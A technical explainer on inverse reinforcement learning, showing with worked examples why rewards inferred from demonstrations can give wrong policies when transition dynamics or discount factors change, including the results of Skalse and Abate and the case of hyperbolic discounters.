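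Potential shaping alone does not stop a reward from transferring to new dynamics, because shaping over full transitions (s, a, s') preserves the policy ordering under every transition function. Transfer can still fail if the observer averaged the shaping into a single reward for each state and action, which ties that reward to the original dynamics τ₁. It can also fail if the demonstrations don't determine how the reward divides among the possible next states, which matters once their probabilities change, or if the new dynamics make it possible to reach states that the demonstrator never could.

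### Shaping averaged over next states

Many methods learn a reward R(s, a) that ignores the next state. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward is r(s, a) and the method finds a shaped version of it. With no s' to refer to, the method can only store the average of the shaping term under the dynamics of the demonstrations:

R̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE₁[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

E₁ is the expectation when the next state follows τ₁, and E₂ will be the same for τ₂. As long as the dynamics are τ₁, this average works as well as the full shaping term. Under τ₂, harmless shaping would need E₂ in place of E₁, so the stored reward is off by

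δ(s, a) = γ(E₁[Φ(s')] − E₂[Φ(s')])

An agent that optimises the stored reward under τ₂ therefore behaves as if the true reward were r + δ.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose an agent at s₀ has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 0 and leads to x, and action b gives a reward of 1 and leads to y. From either state, one more step with no reward ends the episode, so b is better by 1. Now suppose Φ(x) = 10 and the potential is zero everywhere else. The stored rewards are 0 + 0.9·10 = 9 for a, 1 for b, and −10 for leaving x. Action b is still better by 1, because the penalty for leaving x is discounted to −9 and cancels the 9.

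Then the destinations swap, so that a leads to y and b leads to x.

| Return from s₀ | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, before and after the swap | 0 | 1 |
| Stored state-action reward, before | 9 − 0.9·10 = 0 | 1 |
| Stored state-action reward, after | 9 | 1 − 0.9·10 = −8 |
| Shaped reward over full transitions, after | 0 | 10 − 0.9·10 = 1 |

The stored reward now favours a by 17. Action a still gets a bonus of 9 for reaching x, although it no longer goes there, and b leads to the penalty without the bonus. The full-transition version gives the bonus for arriving at x, whichever action leads there, so it still favours b.

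The size of the leftover term depends on how much the potential varies and how much the dynamics have changed:

|δ(s, a)| ≤ γ · (max Φ − min Φ) · D(s, a)

D(s, a) is the share of probability that has moved from some next states to others, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. In the example, all of it has moved, and the error for each action equals the upper bound, 0.9·10·1 = 9. If the episode never ends, these errors can add up, but any policy's return is off by at most max |δ|/(1 − γ), apart from the usual constant. The policy that looks best therefore falls short of the best achievable return by at most twice that amount.

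If the swap happens on only a fraction p of occasions, action a is worth 9p and action b is worth 1 − 9p under the stored reward, so maximizing that reward leads to the wrong action once p exceeds 1/18. With Φ(x) = 1 the threshold would be 5/9, and with Φ(x) = 1,000 it would be 1/1,800. The demonstrations place no limit on the potential, so the threshold helps only an observer who has some other reason to think the potential is small.

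The removal step of the STARC distance also averages over next states. Its output is suitable for comparing two rewards under τ₁ but not for planning under τ₂.

### The advantage function as a reward

If the potential is the optimal value function V∗, the averaged shaped reward is

r(s, a) + γE₁[V∗(s')] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) = A∗(s, a)

This is the advantage function. Used as a reward, it contains the result of all the planning the demonstrator did under τ₁. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "heavily *entangled*" because it judges each action by what the optimal policy would do in the training environment. They show that the simplest version of their adversarial method, which trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from a learner's, learns exactly this reward in the ideal case. This reward equals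 log π(a | s), the myopic reward of the previous section with α = 1.

In one example from Fu and colleagues, action a leads from a start state S to A, and action b leads from S to B. The agent then returns to S, receiving a reward of 1 from A or −1 from B, and chooses again. They use no discounting, but with γ = 0.9 the values are about 4.74 for S, 5.26 for A and 3.26 for B. The advantage is 0 for a, −1.8 for b, and 0 for the return from either state.

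If a and b swap destinations, an agent that maximises the old advantages will keep choosing a. It will go to B every time, and its true return from S will be −4.74, the lowest possible, when it could have been 4.74. If the observer had instead used V∗ to shape the reward over full transitions, the shaped reward for going to B would be −1.8 whichever action led there, and the agent would switch to b.

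The advantage function does not always fail. In the earlier example, x and y are both worth 0, so the leftover term is zero and the advantages still favour b after the swap. The harm comes from changes that send an action to a state with a different value, and these are usually the changes that require a new plan.

Fu and colleagues also saw this failure in experiments. They generated random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the only reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. When the learned reward could depend on the action, their method recovered a shaped advantage function. A policy optimised for that reward under new transition probabilities did only slightly better than choosing at random. In another test, the demonstrator reached a goal in a small maze by going around the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the only way around was on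 the right, but rewards that depended on the action still drew the new agent towards the old route.

They went too far in concluding that a reward that is right under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Their counterexample attaches the shaped rewards to actions, but shaping over full transitions depends on the next state and still gives the right optimal policies under any dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories from each starting state exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. Any policy under any transition function produces such a distribution, so shaping preserves preferences between policies whatever the dynamics.

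A few other pairs of rewards also rank policies the same way under all dynamics. Suppose only one action in one state is rewarded. It gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a certain other state, and no other outcome is possible. Swapping the two numbers changes the action's average reward but keeps it positive, so the better policies are still those that take the action sooner and more often.

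### Redistribution when the probabilities change

To store a reward for every full transition, the observer would need rewards that the old behaviour doesn't reveal. In the example with x and y, the full-transition version gave 10 for reaching x by b, which had never happened before the swap. And when an action has several possible outcomes, the demonstrations determine only the average reward over them, because of successor-state redistribution.

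During the roadworks, a walker with rewards of 0 for both of the street's outcomes behaved exactly like one with rewards of 6 for the café and −6 for the diversion. When the roadworks end and the street is always open, taking it is worth 0 + ½·8 = 4 to the first walker and 6 + ½·8 = 10 to the second. The path is worth 5, so the first should keep taking it and the second should switch to the street. An observer who watched one of them during the roadworks, for however long, could not have predicted whether that walker would switch.

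Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Take any true reward R₁, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁, and yet has an expected reward of exactly L(s, a) under τ₂ for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The proof needs only two equations for each such pair:

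E₁[R₂(s, a, s')] = E₁[R₁(s, a, s')]

E₂[R₂(s, a, s')] = L(s, a)

The unknowns are the rewards R₂(s, a, s') for the different next states. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because both sum to 1, so the two equations always have a solution.

Suppose the street becomes open on 75% of mornings instead of 50%. We can give taking the street an expected reward of L, while keeping its expected reward under the old dynamics at 0, by setting the rewards to 2L for the café and −2L for the diversion. If the street becomes open on only 51% of mornings, we need 50L and −50L. A smaller change in the dynamics requires larger rewards, but such rewards exist however small the change is.

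Skalse and Abate's two conclusions about transfer apply to any behavioural model in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. These models include the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, and any other model computable from Q-values.

- If τ₂ differs from τ₁ for even one action in one state, then some rewards that fit the behaviour equally well under τ₁ have different optimal policies under τ₂.
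- Every group of rewards that fit the same behaviour under τ₁ contains pairs whose STARC distance under τ₂ is 1, the maximum, or as close to 1 as we like.

For the first, we can pick an action whose consequences have changed and set L high enough to make that action the best, or low enough to make it bad. For the second, take a reward R† that averages to zero under τ₁ for every action but affects the ranking of policies under τ₂. Adding any multiple of R† to the true reward R leaves behaviour under τ₁ unchanged, so R + 1,000R† and R − 1,000R† both fit that behaviour. Under τ₂, the R† terms outweigh R, so the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

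Some predictions still hold. A policy that never takes an action whose consequences have changed produces the same trajectories under both transition functions, so its expected return is the same. All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator therefore still rank such policies the same way. After the roadworks, the observer can still compare leaving the park by the lane with leaving it by the gate, but can't tell whether the street is now better than the path.

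### The slippery grid

To show why even similar environments can be a problem, Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can choose to move up, down, left or right on a square grid that wraps around at the edges. In the slippery version, choosing right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability ⅓. The other three actions slip in the same way. In the deterministic version, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

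The following two rewards depend only on the direction of the actual move.

| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or straight down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, choosing right has an expected reward of 1 under the first reward function and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Choosing left gives −1 under both, and choosing up or down gives 0, because the two diagonals cancel. Each action therefore has the same expected reward under both functions, so any of the three standard demonstrators would behave the same way under either.

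On the deterministic grid the diagonal moves never happen, so choosing right gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and choosing left gives the reverse. An observer who watched an agent head right on the slippery grid and inferred the wrong one of the two rewards would send the agent left on the deterministic grid, which is the worst possible choice.

A much smaller change in the dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose the second reward instead gives −199 for a straight move right and 101 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, the expected reward for choosing right is still (−199 + 101 + 101)/3 = 1. If the grid becomes slightly less slippery, so that the agent goes straight with probability 0.34 and along each diagonal with probability 0.33, the expected reward for choosing right becomes −199·0.34 + 101·0.66 = −1, and the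 two rewards are again exact opposites.

### Mistaken assumptions about the dynamics

So far the observer has known τ₁. But a behavioural model needs the transition function that the demonstrator plans with, and the observer might be wrong about τ₁ or about what the demonstrator believes it to be.

Suppose the Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 hasn't heard about the roadworks and thinks the street always leads to the café. The street's advantage is then −1, and the walker chooses it on 27% of mornings. The observer knows that the street is closed half the time and assumes that the walker knows it too. Even if the observer somehow has the right values for home, the café and the park (5, 8 and 6), they will infer an expected reward for the street of

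−1 + 5 − ½·(½·8 + ½·6) = 0.5

The true figure is 0, so the observer has mistaken ignorance of the roadworks for a mild liking for the street. The error is ½·(8 − 7), which has the same form as the earlier leftover term, with the value function in place of the potential.

Skalse and Abate ask whether an observer who assumes the transition function τ₁ can still rely on the inferred reward when the behaviour came from a different one, τ₂. The observer may use the reward under any transition function τ₃, including τ₁ or τ₂. For models in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, they prove that no choice of τ₃ or discount factor guarantees the right optimal policies.

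The proof uses the fact that τ₃ can't equal both τ₁ and τ₂. If τ₃ differs from τ₁, the rewards that look equally good to the observer do not all have the same optimal policies under τ₃. If τ₃ differs from τ₂, two demonstrators with different optimal policies under τ₃ could have behaved identically under τ₂, and the observer would draw the same conclusion about both. So even an observer who uses the reward only in the demonstrator's real environment has no guarantee.

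Skalse and Abate also show that a small mistake about the dynamics doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. However close τ₁ and τ₂ are, the STARC distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This figure comes from the earlier result about pairs of rewards at a distance of 1. If two such rewards produce the same behaviour, the observer infers the same reward from both, and no reward can be closer than 0.5 to both of them. For comparison, the rewards of the person who wanted the purchase and the person who just liked being paid were 0.41 apart.

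Skalse and Abate mention earlier work on problems of this kind. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic for inference. In 2021, Viano and colleagues designed an algorithm to be more robust to mistaken dynamics.

### How much the worst cases matter

These theorems are about guarantees that must hold for every possible reward, so they don't show that a typical inference fails. In the nearly unchanged grid, the rival reward had to be −199 for going straight and 101 for slipping, and few observers would consider it plausible.

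Limiting the size of the rewards gives some protection. Suppose two reward functions have the same expected rewards under τ₁, and neither gives a reward larger than M in absolute value. Their expected rewards for an action under τ₂ can differ by at most 4M·D(s, a), where D is again the share of probability that has moved. A small enough change in the dynamics therefore can't reverse a choice in which the best action leads by a wide margin. The theorem about STARC distances doesn't reflect this, because it allows rewards of any size.

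Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who thinks the true reward is probably simple and so uses an algorithm that prefers simple rewards. This observer could be right with high probability if the algorithm is reliable among simple rewards. But simplicity helps less when the change is large. The rival reward in the original grid example is also simple, since it uses only the values 1, 2, -1 and -2, and it would suit a skater who prefers skidding to gliding.

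The redistribution theorems also require a reward that depends on the next state. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, the transfer results do not apply. Skalse and Abate add that the results about mistaken dynamics, which follow from the transfer results, may not apply either.

The averaged shaping term remains, however. In the example with x and y, an observer who considers only state-action rewards could have chosen Φ(x) = −10 instead of 10. The stored rewards would then be −9 for a, 1 for b and 10 for leaving x, which fit the old behaviour just as well. After the swap, a is worth −9 and b is worth 10 under these rewards, so an agent maximising them picks b, while an agent maximising the rewards with Φ(x) = 10 picks a. Skalse and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment every potential can still be used with state-action rewards, because the action determines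 the next state.

Mistaken dynamics remain a problem. According to Skalse and Abate, an observer who is wrong about the dynamics can still recover the full policy ordering from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator only if, for every reward the observer considers, behaviour under τ₂ looks exactly like that of a noisier or less noisy demonstrator under τ₁. Few changes in the dynamics would affect behaviour so uniformly.

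Whether a person's reward depends on the next state is partly a matter of how we define the states. If a walker is furious about diversions, their reward depends on where the street leads. We could instead add a state called "just been diverted" and attach the reward to leaving it, which Skalse and colleagues note is a standard kind of rewriting. The ambiguity remains, though. If "just been diverted" has a potential of −t and "just found the street open" has a potential of t, the two average to zero while both are equally likely. The shaping then leaves the reward for choosing the street unchanged and only moves reward between what follows the two outcomes. The redistribution in the old description becomes averaged shaping in the new one, and it causes the same error when the probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the observer may have no data about the added states. Leaving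 them out amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care which outcome occurs.

### States that the demonstrator never reached

A change in the dynamics can also make new states reachable, and the old trajectories contain no information about the rewards there. Skalse and colleagues say that if the reachable states are very different in the new environment, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

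Zero isn't a neutral value for missing data, though it is a natural choice. Suppose builders reroute the street so that it leads to a station the walker could never reach before, and the walk ends there. The observer has stored a reward for each full transition and fills in 0 for this new one.

- With the original rewards, the path is worth 5 and the street 0, so the observer recommends the path.
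- With V∗ as the potential, the path is worth 0 and so is the street, so the observer is indifferent.
- With Φ(home) = 20 and zero elsewhere, the path is worth 5 − 20 = −15 and the street 0, so the observer recommends the station.

All three versions fit the old behaviour perfectly, and the observer used the same rule for missing data each time. The recommendations differ because the zero assigned to the new transition was not shaped like the other rewards. Correct shaping would have subtracted the potential of home from that reward too. Even then, the observer would need to know how the walker values the station, which they could not learn from the old walks.

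An optimal demonstrator's behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined. If the gate's reward is 7 instead of 6 and there are no roadworks, an optimal walker never takes the lane. If someone then locks the gate, the lane becomes the only way out of the park. With the lane's true reward of 2, going through the park is worth 2 + ½·(2 + ½·8) = 5, compared with 4 for the street. But the walks before the gate was locked would have been the same if the lane's reward had been −10, which would make going through the park worth 2 + ½·(−10 + ½·8) = −1 and the street the better choice.

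A Boltzmann-rational walker would have taken the lane occasionally, and the observer could have inferred from the frequency of those trips that the park is still the better route. Noisy demonstrations can therefore prepare an observer for the loss of a favourite route, as long as the alternatives were already open and still lead to the same places.

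## When the discounting changes

An observer can also learn a reward from an impatient person and then use it to plan with more patience. A savings adviser, for example, might infer what clients enjoy from how they spend their money, and then recommend plans that give later years more weight than the clients do. The dynamics and the clients' reward stay the same, but the discount factor changes from γ₁ to γ₂.

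Successor-state redistribution is harmless when the discount factor changes, because it leaves the expected reward of every action the same at any discount factor. Potential shaping causes the problem, because its terms cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them.

### What the shaping leaves behind

The demonstrator's behaviour leaves the observer free to add γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. For someone who discounts by γ₂, the harmless term would be γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s). We can split the first into the second plus a remainder:

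γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The part in brackets cancels along every trajectory as usual, but the remainder makes an agent that optimises the shaped reward with γ₂ act as if entering s' brought an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). The agent therefore avoids states with a high potential if it is more patient than the demonstrator, and seeks them out if it is less patient.

The damage depends on how much the potential varies. The leftover rewards of any two policies, added up with discount factor γ₂, differ by at most |γ₁ − γ₂| · (max Φ − min Φ)/(1 − γ₂). The agent will prefer a worse policy to the best one only if the difference in leftover rewards makes up for the true loss. Its regret, the true return it loses, therefore has the same limit:

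regret ≤ |γ₁ − γ₂| · (max Φ − min Φ) / (1 − γ₂)

Terminal states count here, with a potential of zero. Dividing by 1 − γ₂ accounts for a remainder at every step of an endless episode, so the limit is much lower when episodes are short.

### The detour and the loan

Skalse and Abate use a three-state environment to explain the problem. From s₀, the agent can go directly to s₂, where the episode ends, or go to s₁ first. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. The demonstrator's discount factor is γ₁ = 0.9, and the observer wants to plan with γ₂ = 0.99.

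If s₁ has a potential of 20 and the other two states have a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9·20 = 18 for the first leg of the detour and 2 − 20 = −18 for the second.

| | Direct route | Detour, original reward | Detour, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 | 0, then 2 | 18, then −18 |
| Return with γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9·2 = 1.8 | 18 − 0.9·18 = 1.8 |
| Return with γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.99·2 = 1.98 | 18 − 0.99·18 = 0.18 |

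At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 1.8 under both rewards, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 69% of the time. At 0.99, the detour's value rises to 1.98 under the true reward, but the shaped reward favors the direct route because the leftover term, (0.9 − 0.99)·20, lowers the detour's value by 1.8. A planner that optimizes the shaped reward therefore gets a true return of 1 instead of 1.98. This regret of 0.98 is within the limit, which is 0.09·20 = 1.8 here because the agent passes through s₁ at most once.

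The shaping adds 18 to the reward for taking the detour and subtracts 20 one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. The same shaping makes the detour less attractive to a more patient person and more attractive to a less patient one. The observer can't detect it in this demonstrator's behaviour because it doesn't change which option the demonstrator prefers.

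### Why close discount factors are not close enough

Skalse and Abate prove two results about changing the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂ in their 2024 paper. Both apply to any behavioural model in which shaping with γ₁ leaves behaviour unchanged, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models. Theorem 54 states that if γ₂ differs from γ₁, some rewards that fit the same behaviour have different optimal policies under γ₂. Theorem 55 states that every group of rewards that fit the same behaviour then contains pairs that rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite orders under γ₂, with a STARC distance of 1 or as close to 1 as we like.

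The only condition is that in at least one state, the choice of action affects what comes next. Otherwise, nobody would have to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, and the discount factor wouldn't matter.

In the three-state environment, the only decision is which route to take. The original and shaped rewards give opposite answers at 0.99, so their distance is already 1. A smaller change in the discount factor only calls for a larger loan. The shaped reward gives the wrong answer whenever the potential X of s₁ satisfies

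X > (2γ₂ − 1)/(γ₂ − 0.9)

For γ₂ = 0.91 the potential has to exceed 82, and for γ₂ = 0.901 it has to exceed 802. The demonstrations don't rule out potentials that large, so no gap between the two discount factors is small enough to be safe in the worst case.

A limit on the potential changes this. Suppose the observer knows that no reward is larger than M in absolute value, and considers only such rewards. Every optimal value under γ₁ then lies between −M/(1 − γ₁) and M/(1 − γ₁). Shaping subtracts Φ from the optimal value, so Φ is a difference between two of these values and can't exceed 2M/(1 − γ₁) in size. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

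regret ≤ 4M · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.91, the regret is at most 4.4M. Returns discounted at γ₂ can range over at most 22M, so the guarantee rules out losses of more than a fifth of that range. With γ₂ = 0.901, the bound falls to 2% of the range. Close discount factors therefore help an observer who has reason to believe that rewards are modest.

However, the guarantee covers only the absolute loss, so it is weak if the demonstrator's real stakes are far below M. Someone choosing between two breakfasts might care about a difference of 0.01. If the observer allows rewards of up to 100, even a tiny leftover term can decide that choice. For the same reason, a limit on size doesn't help with the theorem about STARC distances, which ignore scale.

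Restricting rewards to functions of the state and action doesn't help either. It rules out redistribution, but rewards can still be shaped using the expected potential of the next state, E[Φ(s')]. Changing the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂ then leaves the term (γ₁ − γ₂)E[Φ(s')], which has the same effect.

### A wrongly assumed discount factor

So far the observer has known the demonstrator's discount factor. Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who assumes γ₁ when the demonstrator uses a different factor, γ₂. The observer then has no guarantee of finding a reward with the right optimal policies, whichever discount factor γ₃ is used to compare the inferred reward with the true one (Theorem 63). However close γ₁ and γ₂ are, the observer also can't guarantee a bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance between the two rewards (Theorem 74). The proofs follow those for mistaken dynamics, since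 γ₃ can't equal both γ₁ and γ₂.

For example, suppose a friend offers someone an interest-free loan of 10, repayable at the next step. This person has a discount factor of 0.99, so the loan is worth 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 to them. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they accept 52% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 thinks the loan is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and expects them to accept 73% of the time. If the observer knows how much the person values money, they can explain the lower acceptance rate only by inferring a dislike of borrowing worth 0.9, when the person is actually just more patient than the observer assumed.

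The mistake does no harm as long as the observer keeps the wrong reward together with the wrong discount factor. The observer then values the loan at 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is correct. But if the observer later learns that the discount factor is 0.99 and corrects only that, keeping the inferred reward, the loan seems to be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and they will wrongly advise the person to refuse it.

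Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor γ surprising, because reinforcement learning researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy.

### Estimating the discount factor from choices

Perhaps the observer could estimate the discount factor along with the reward. Economists have studied this for decades in dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the field's standard models are closely related to the entropy-based ones in IRL and give the same formula for choice probabilities. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, such as a lower car tax, so imitating past behaviour isn't enough.

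Choices alone don't reveal the discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that whatever discount factor we assume, some utility function fits the observed choices exactly, a version of a result from the 1990s and 2000s. In the three-state environment, for example, the demonstrator takes the detour 69% of the time because it is worth 0.8 more than the direct route. A discount factor of 0.9 and a final reward of 2 fit that rate, but so do 0.5 and 3.6, or 0.99 and about 1.82.

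To identify a person's discount factor, economists look for something that affects the person's future rewards but not their current ones. They call the assumption that current rewards stay the same an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that each such restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown.

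Suppose the detour leads past a shop that is open on 80% of Tuesdays and 20% of Wednesdays, and the walker can't check in advance. When it is open, the walker leaves without buying anything on 13.5% of visits. If leaving is worth 0 and the walker follows the MCE model with α = 1, an open shop has a soft value of −log 0.135, or about 2. A closed one is worth 0. The expected value of reaching the shop is therefore 1.6 on Tuesdays and 0.4 on Wednesdays, and the walker discounts it by one step. If the detour itself is equally pleasant on both days, everything else cancels when we compare them:

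log-odds of the detour on Tuesday − log-odds on Wednesday = γ(1.6 − 0.4) = 1.2γ

If the observed difference is 1.08, then γ = 0.9.

The answer depends on the assumption that leaving an open shop is worth the same as finding it closed. If leaving were worth 0.4 more, perhaps because the walker enjoys browsing, an open shop would be worth 2.4 and the same data would give γ = 0.75. Setting the reward of one option to zero in every state is a standard step in this field, and it amounts to choosing a potential. Abbring and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantive assumption that choice data can't refute. In longer problems the equation can also have several solutions, so the observer may be left with a short list of discount factors.

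### People who change their minds

All of this assumes that the demonstrator has a discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point to extensive evidence from the behavioural sciences that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward at delay t the weight

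d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k is a positive number that sets how impatient they are. With k = 1, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The first step of waiting halves the weight of a reward, but the step from 30 to 31 reduces it by only about 3%.

Such a person can reverse their preferences as time passes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With k = 1 and delays in days, the distant amounts are worth 110/32 = 3.44 and 100/31 = 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they are worth 55 and 100, and the person takes the $100. Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal, because moving every reward closer by n steps divides all the weights by the same number, γⁿ. No other form of discounting has this property.

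Ordinary shaping terms don't cancel for a hyperbolic discounter. For a state s' entered at step t + 1, shaping adds γΦ(s') with discount weight d(t) and subtracts Φ(s') with weight d(t + 1). These terms cancel only if d(t + 1)/d(t) = γ at every step, but for a hyperbolic discounter that ratio rises over time. The rewards that fit such a person's behaviour equally well must therefore be related in a different way.

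### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the reversal with a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying, the person can exercise or go home, and after exercising, they enjoy the benefits. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − ½·16 + ⅓·30 = 1. Going home is worth 0, so the person would like to join and exercise. Once they have the membership, exercising is the next step and is worth −16 + ½·30 = −1, so they would now rather go home. They have learned nothing new, and their reward function is the same.

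There is therefore no single answer to what the best policy is for this person. Skalse and Abate define three.

- A resolute person keeps to the preferences they had at the start. They buy the membership and exercise.
- A naive person always follows the plan that looks best at the moment and expects to stick to it. They buy the membership and then go home.
- A sophisticated person correctly predicts their own later choices. They know that they wouldn't use the membership, so they go home without buying it.

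With exponential discounting, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality.

Both kinds of person also have noisy versions, which use different Q-values in the Boltzmann formula. For the naive person, Q_N(s, a) is the value of action a if they then followed the plan that looks best now. For the sophisticated person, Q_S(s, a) is its value given what they would actually prefer to do later. In state s₀, buying has a value of 1 for the naive person and −1 for the sophisticated one. With β = 1, the naive person buys 73% of the time and the sophisticated one 27% of the time. Once they are members, both exercise 27% of the time.

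An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread both the naive and the sophisticated person. No discount factor makes it optimal to pay 1 for a membership and not use it, so the observer has to conclude that the naive person enjoys buying memberships, while the sophisticated person just seems to dislike exercise.

### Shaping for naive and sophisticated people

Even an observer who knows which kind of person they are watching, and knows the discount function, faces an ambiguity like the one for ordinary demonstrators. Ordinary shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every optimal Q-value. Skalse and Abate turn this effect into a definition. Two rewards differ by naive potential shaping if, for some function Φ of states,

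Q_N for the second reward = Q_N for the first reward − Φ(s)

in every state and for every action. Sophisticated potential shaping has the same definition with Q_S in place of Q_N. They prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-naive person determines the reward exactly up to naive shaping, and that of a Boltzmann-sophisticated person up to sophisticated shaping. Every potential gives such a reward in an environment where all episodes end within a fixed number of steps. They use such environments because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, so a hyperbolic discounter could assign infinite value to a reward that never stops. They don't have an exact result for the resolute person, whose choice in a state can depend on how much time has passed.

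Unlike ordinary shaping, this case has no simple formula for the new reward, but we can find it by working backwards from the end. In the gym example, let the potential be 30 in the state where the person enjoys the benefits and 0 elsewhere.

1. Enjoying the benefits was worth 30, so its new reward is 30 − 30 = 0.
2. Exercising must still be worth −1. Nothing good follows it any more, so its new reward is −1.
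3. Buying must still be worth 1 to the naive person. The best plan for a new member is now to go home, which adds 0, so buying has a new reward of 1.
4. For the sophisticated person, buying must still be worth −1. They would go home afterwards under either reward, so its reward stays at −1.

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Best plan with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise, worth 8.9 |
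| After naive shaping | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home, worth 1 |
| After sophisticated shaping | −1 | −1 | 0 | Go home at once, worth 0 |

A naive person with the first reward behaves exactly like a naive person with the second, even though the first wants to be fit and gives in to temptation, while the second likes buying memberships and gets nothing from exercise. An adviser planning patiently on their behalf, with γ = 0.9, should send the first person to the gym and let the second buy a membership and go home. Likewise, no amount of watching would let the adviser determine whether a sophisticated person who stays at home is avoiding a plan they know they would abandon or has no use for the gym at all.

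Skalse and Abate prove that this problem extends well beyond the gym example. In every environment of this kind where the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some non-terminal state, every true reward has an alternative that fits the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. The exception is when the first step of waiting reduces a reward's weight by exactly the factor γ, so that d(1)/d(0) = γ. For the person at the gym, that means γ = ½. Even then, a second theorem shows that the failure occurs in some environments, because the later weights don't match.

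Unlike ordinary shaping over full transitions, naive and sophisticated shaping also depend on the dynamics. Suppose everyone knows the gym has closed, so members can only go home. A naive person with the original reward will usually stop buying memberships, since buying is now worth −1, but one with the second reward will keep buying them, since buying is still worth 1.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

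In practice, observers make further assumptions about what people could plausibly want. Evans and colleagues simulated a person who walks around a small grid to find lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive walker sets out for the café but gives in when close to the doughnuts. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

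The algorithm considers many possible walkers. Each has utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a degree of noise and a degree of impatience, and may be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The algorithm calculates how probable the observed walk is for each walker and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. From the walk that ends in doughnuts, it infers that the walker is either very noisy or naive. A naive walker must prefer the café to the doughnuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts.

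In another test, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café walk as noise. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought so, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That range includes an even split, so the result shows that people don't simply count choices, but it hardly shows that they agree on the café.

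People also needed context before they blamed temptation. After seeing two earlier walks to the café, a group of 120 rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the new walk. Participants who saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or preferred one shop to another. The algorithm ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits these walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

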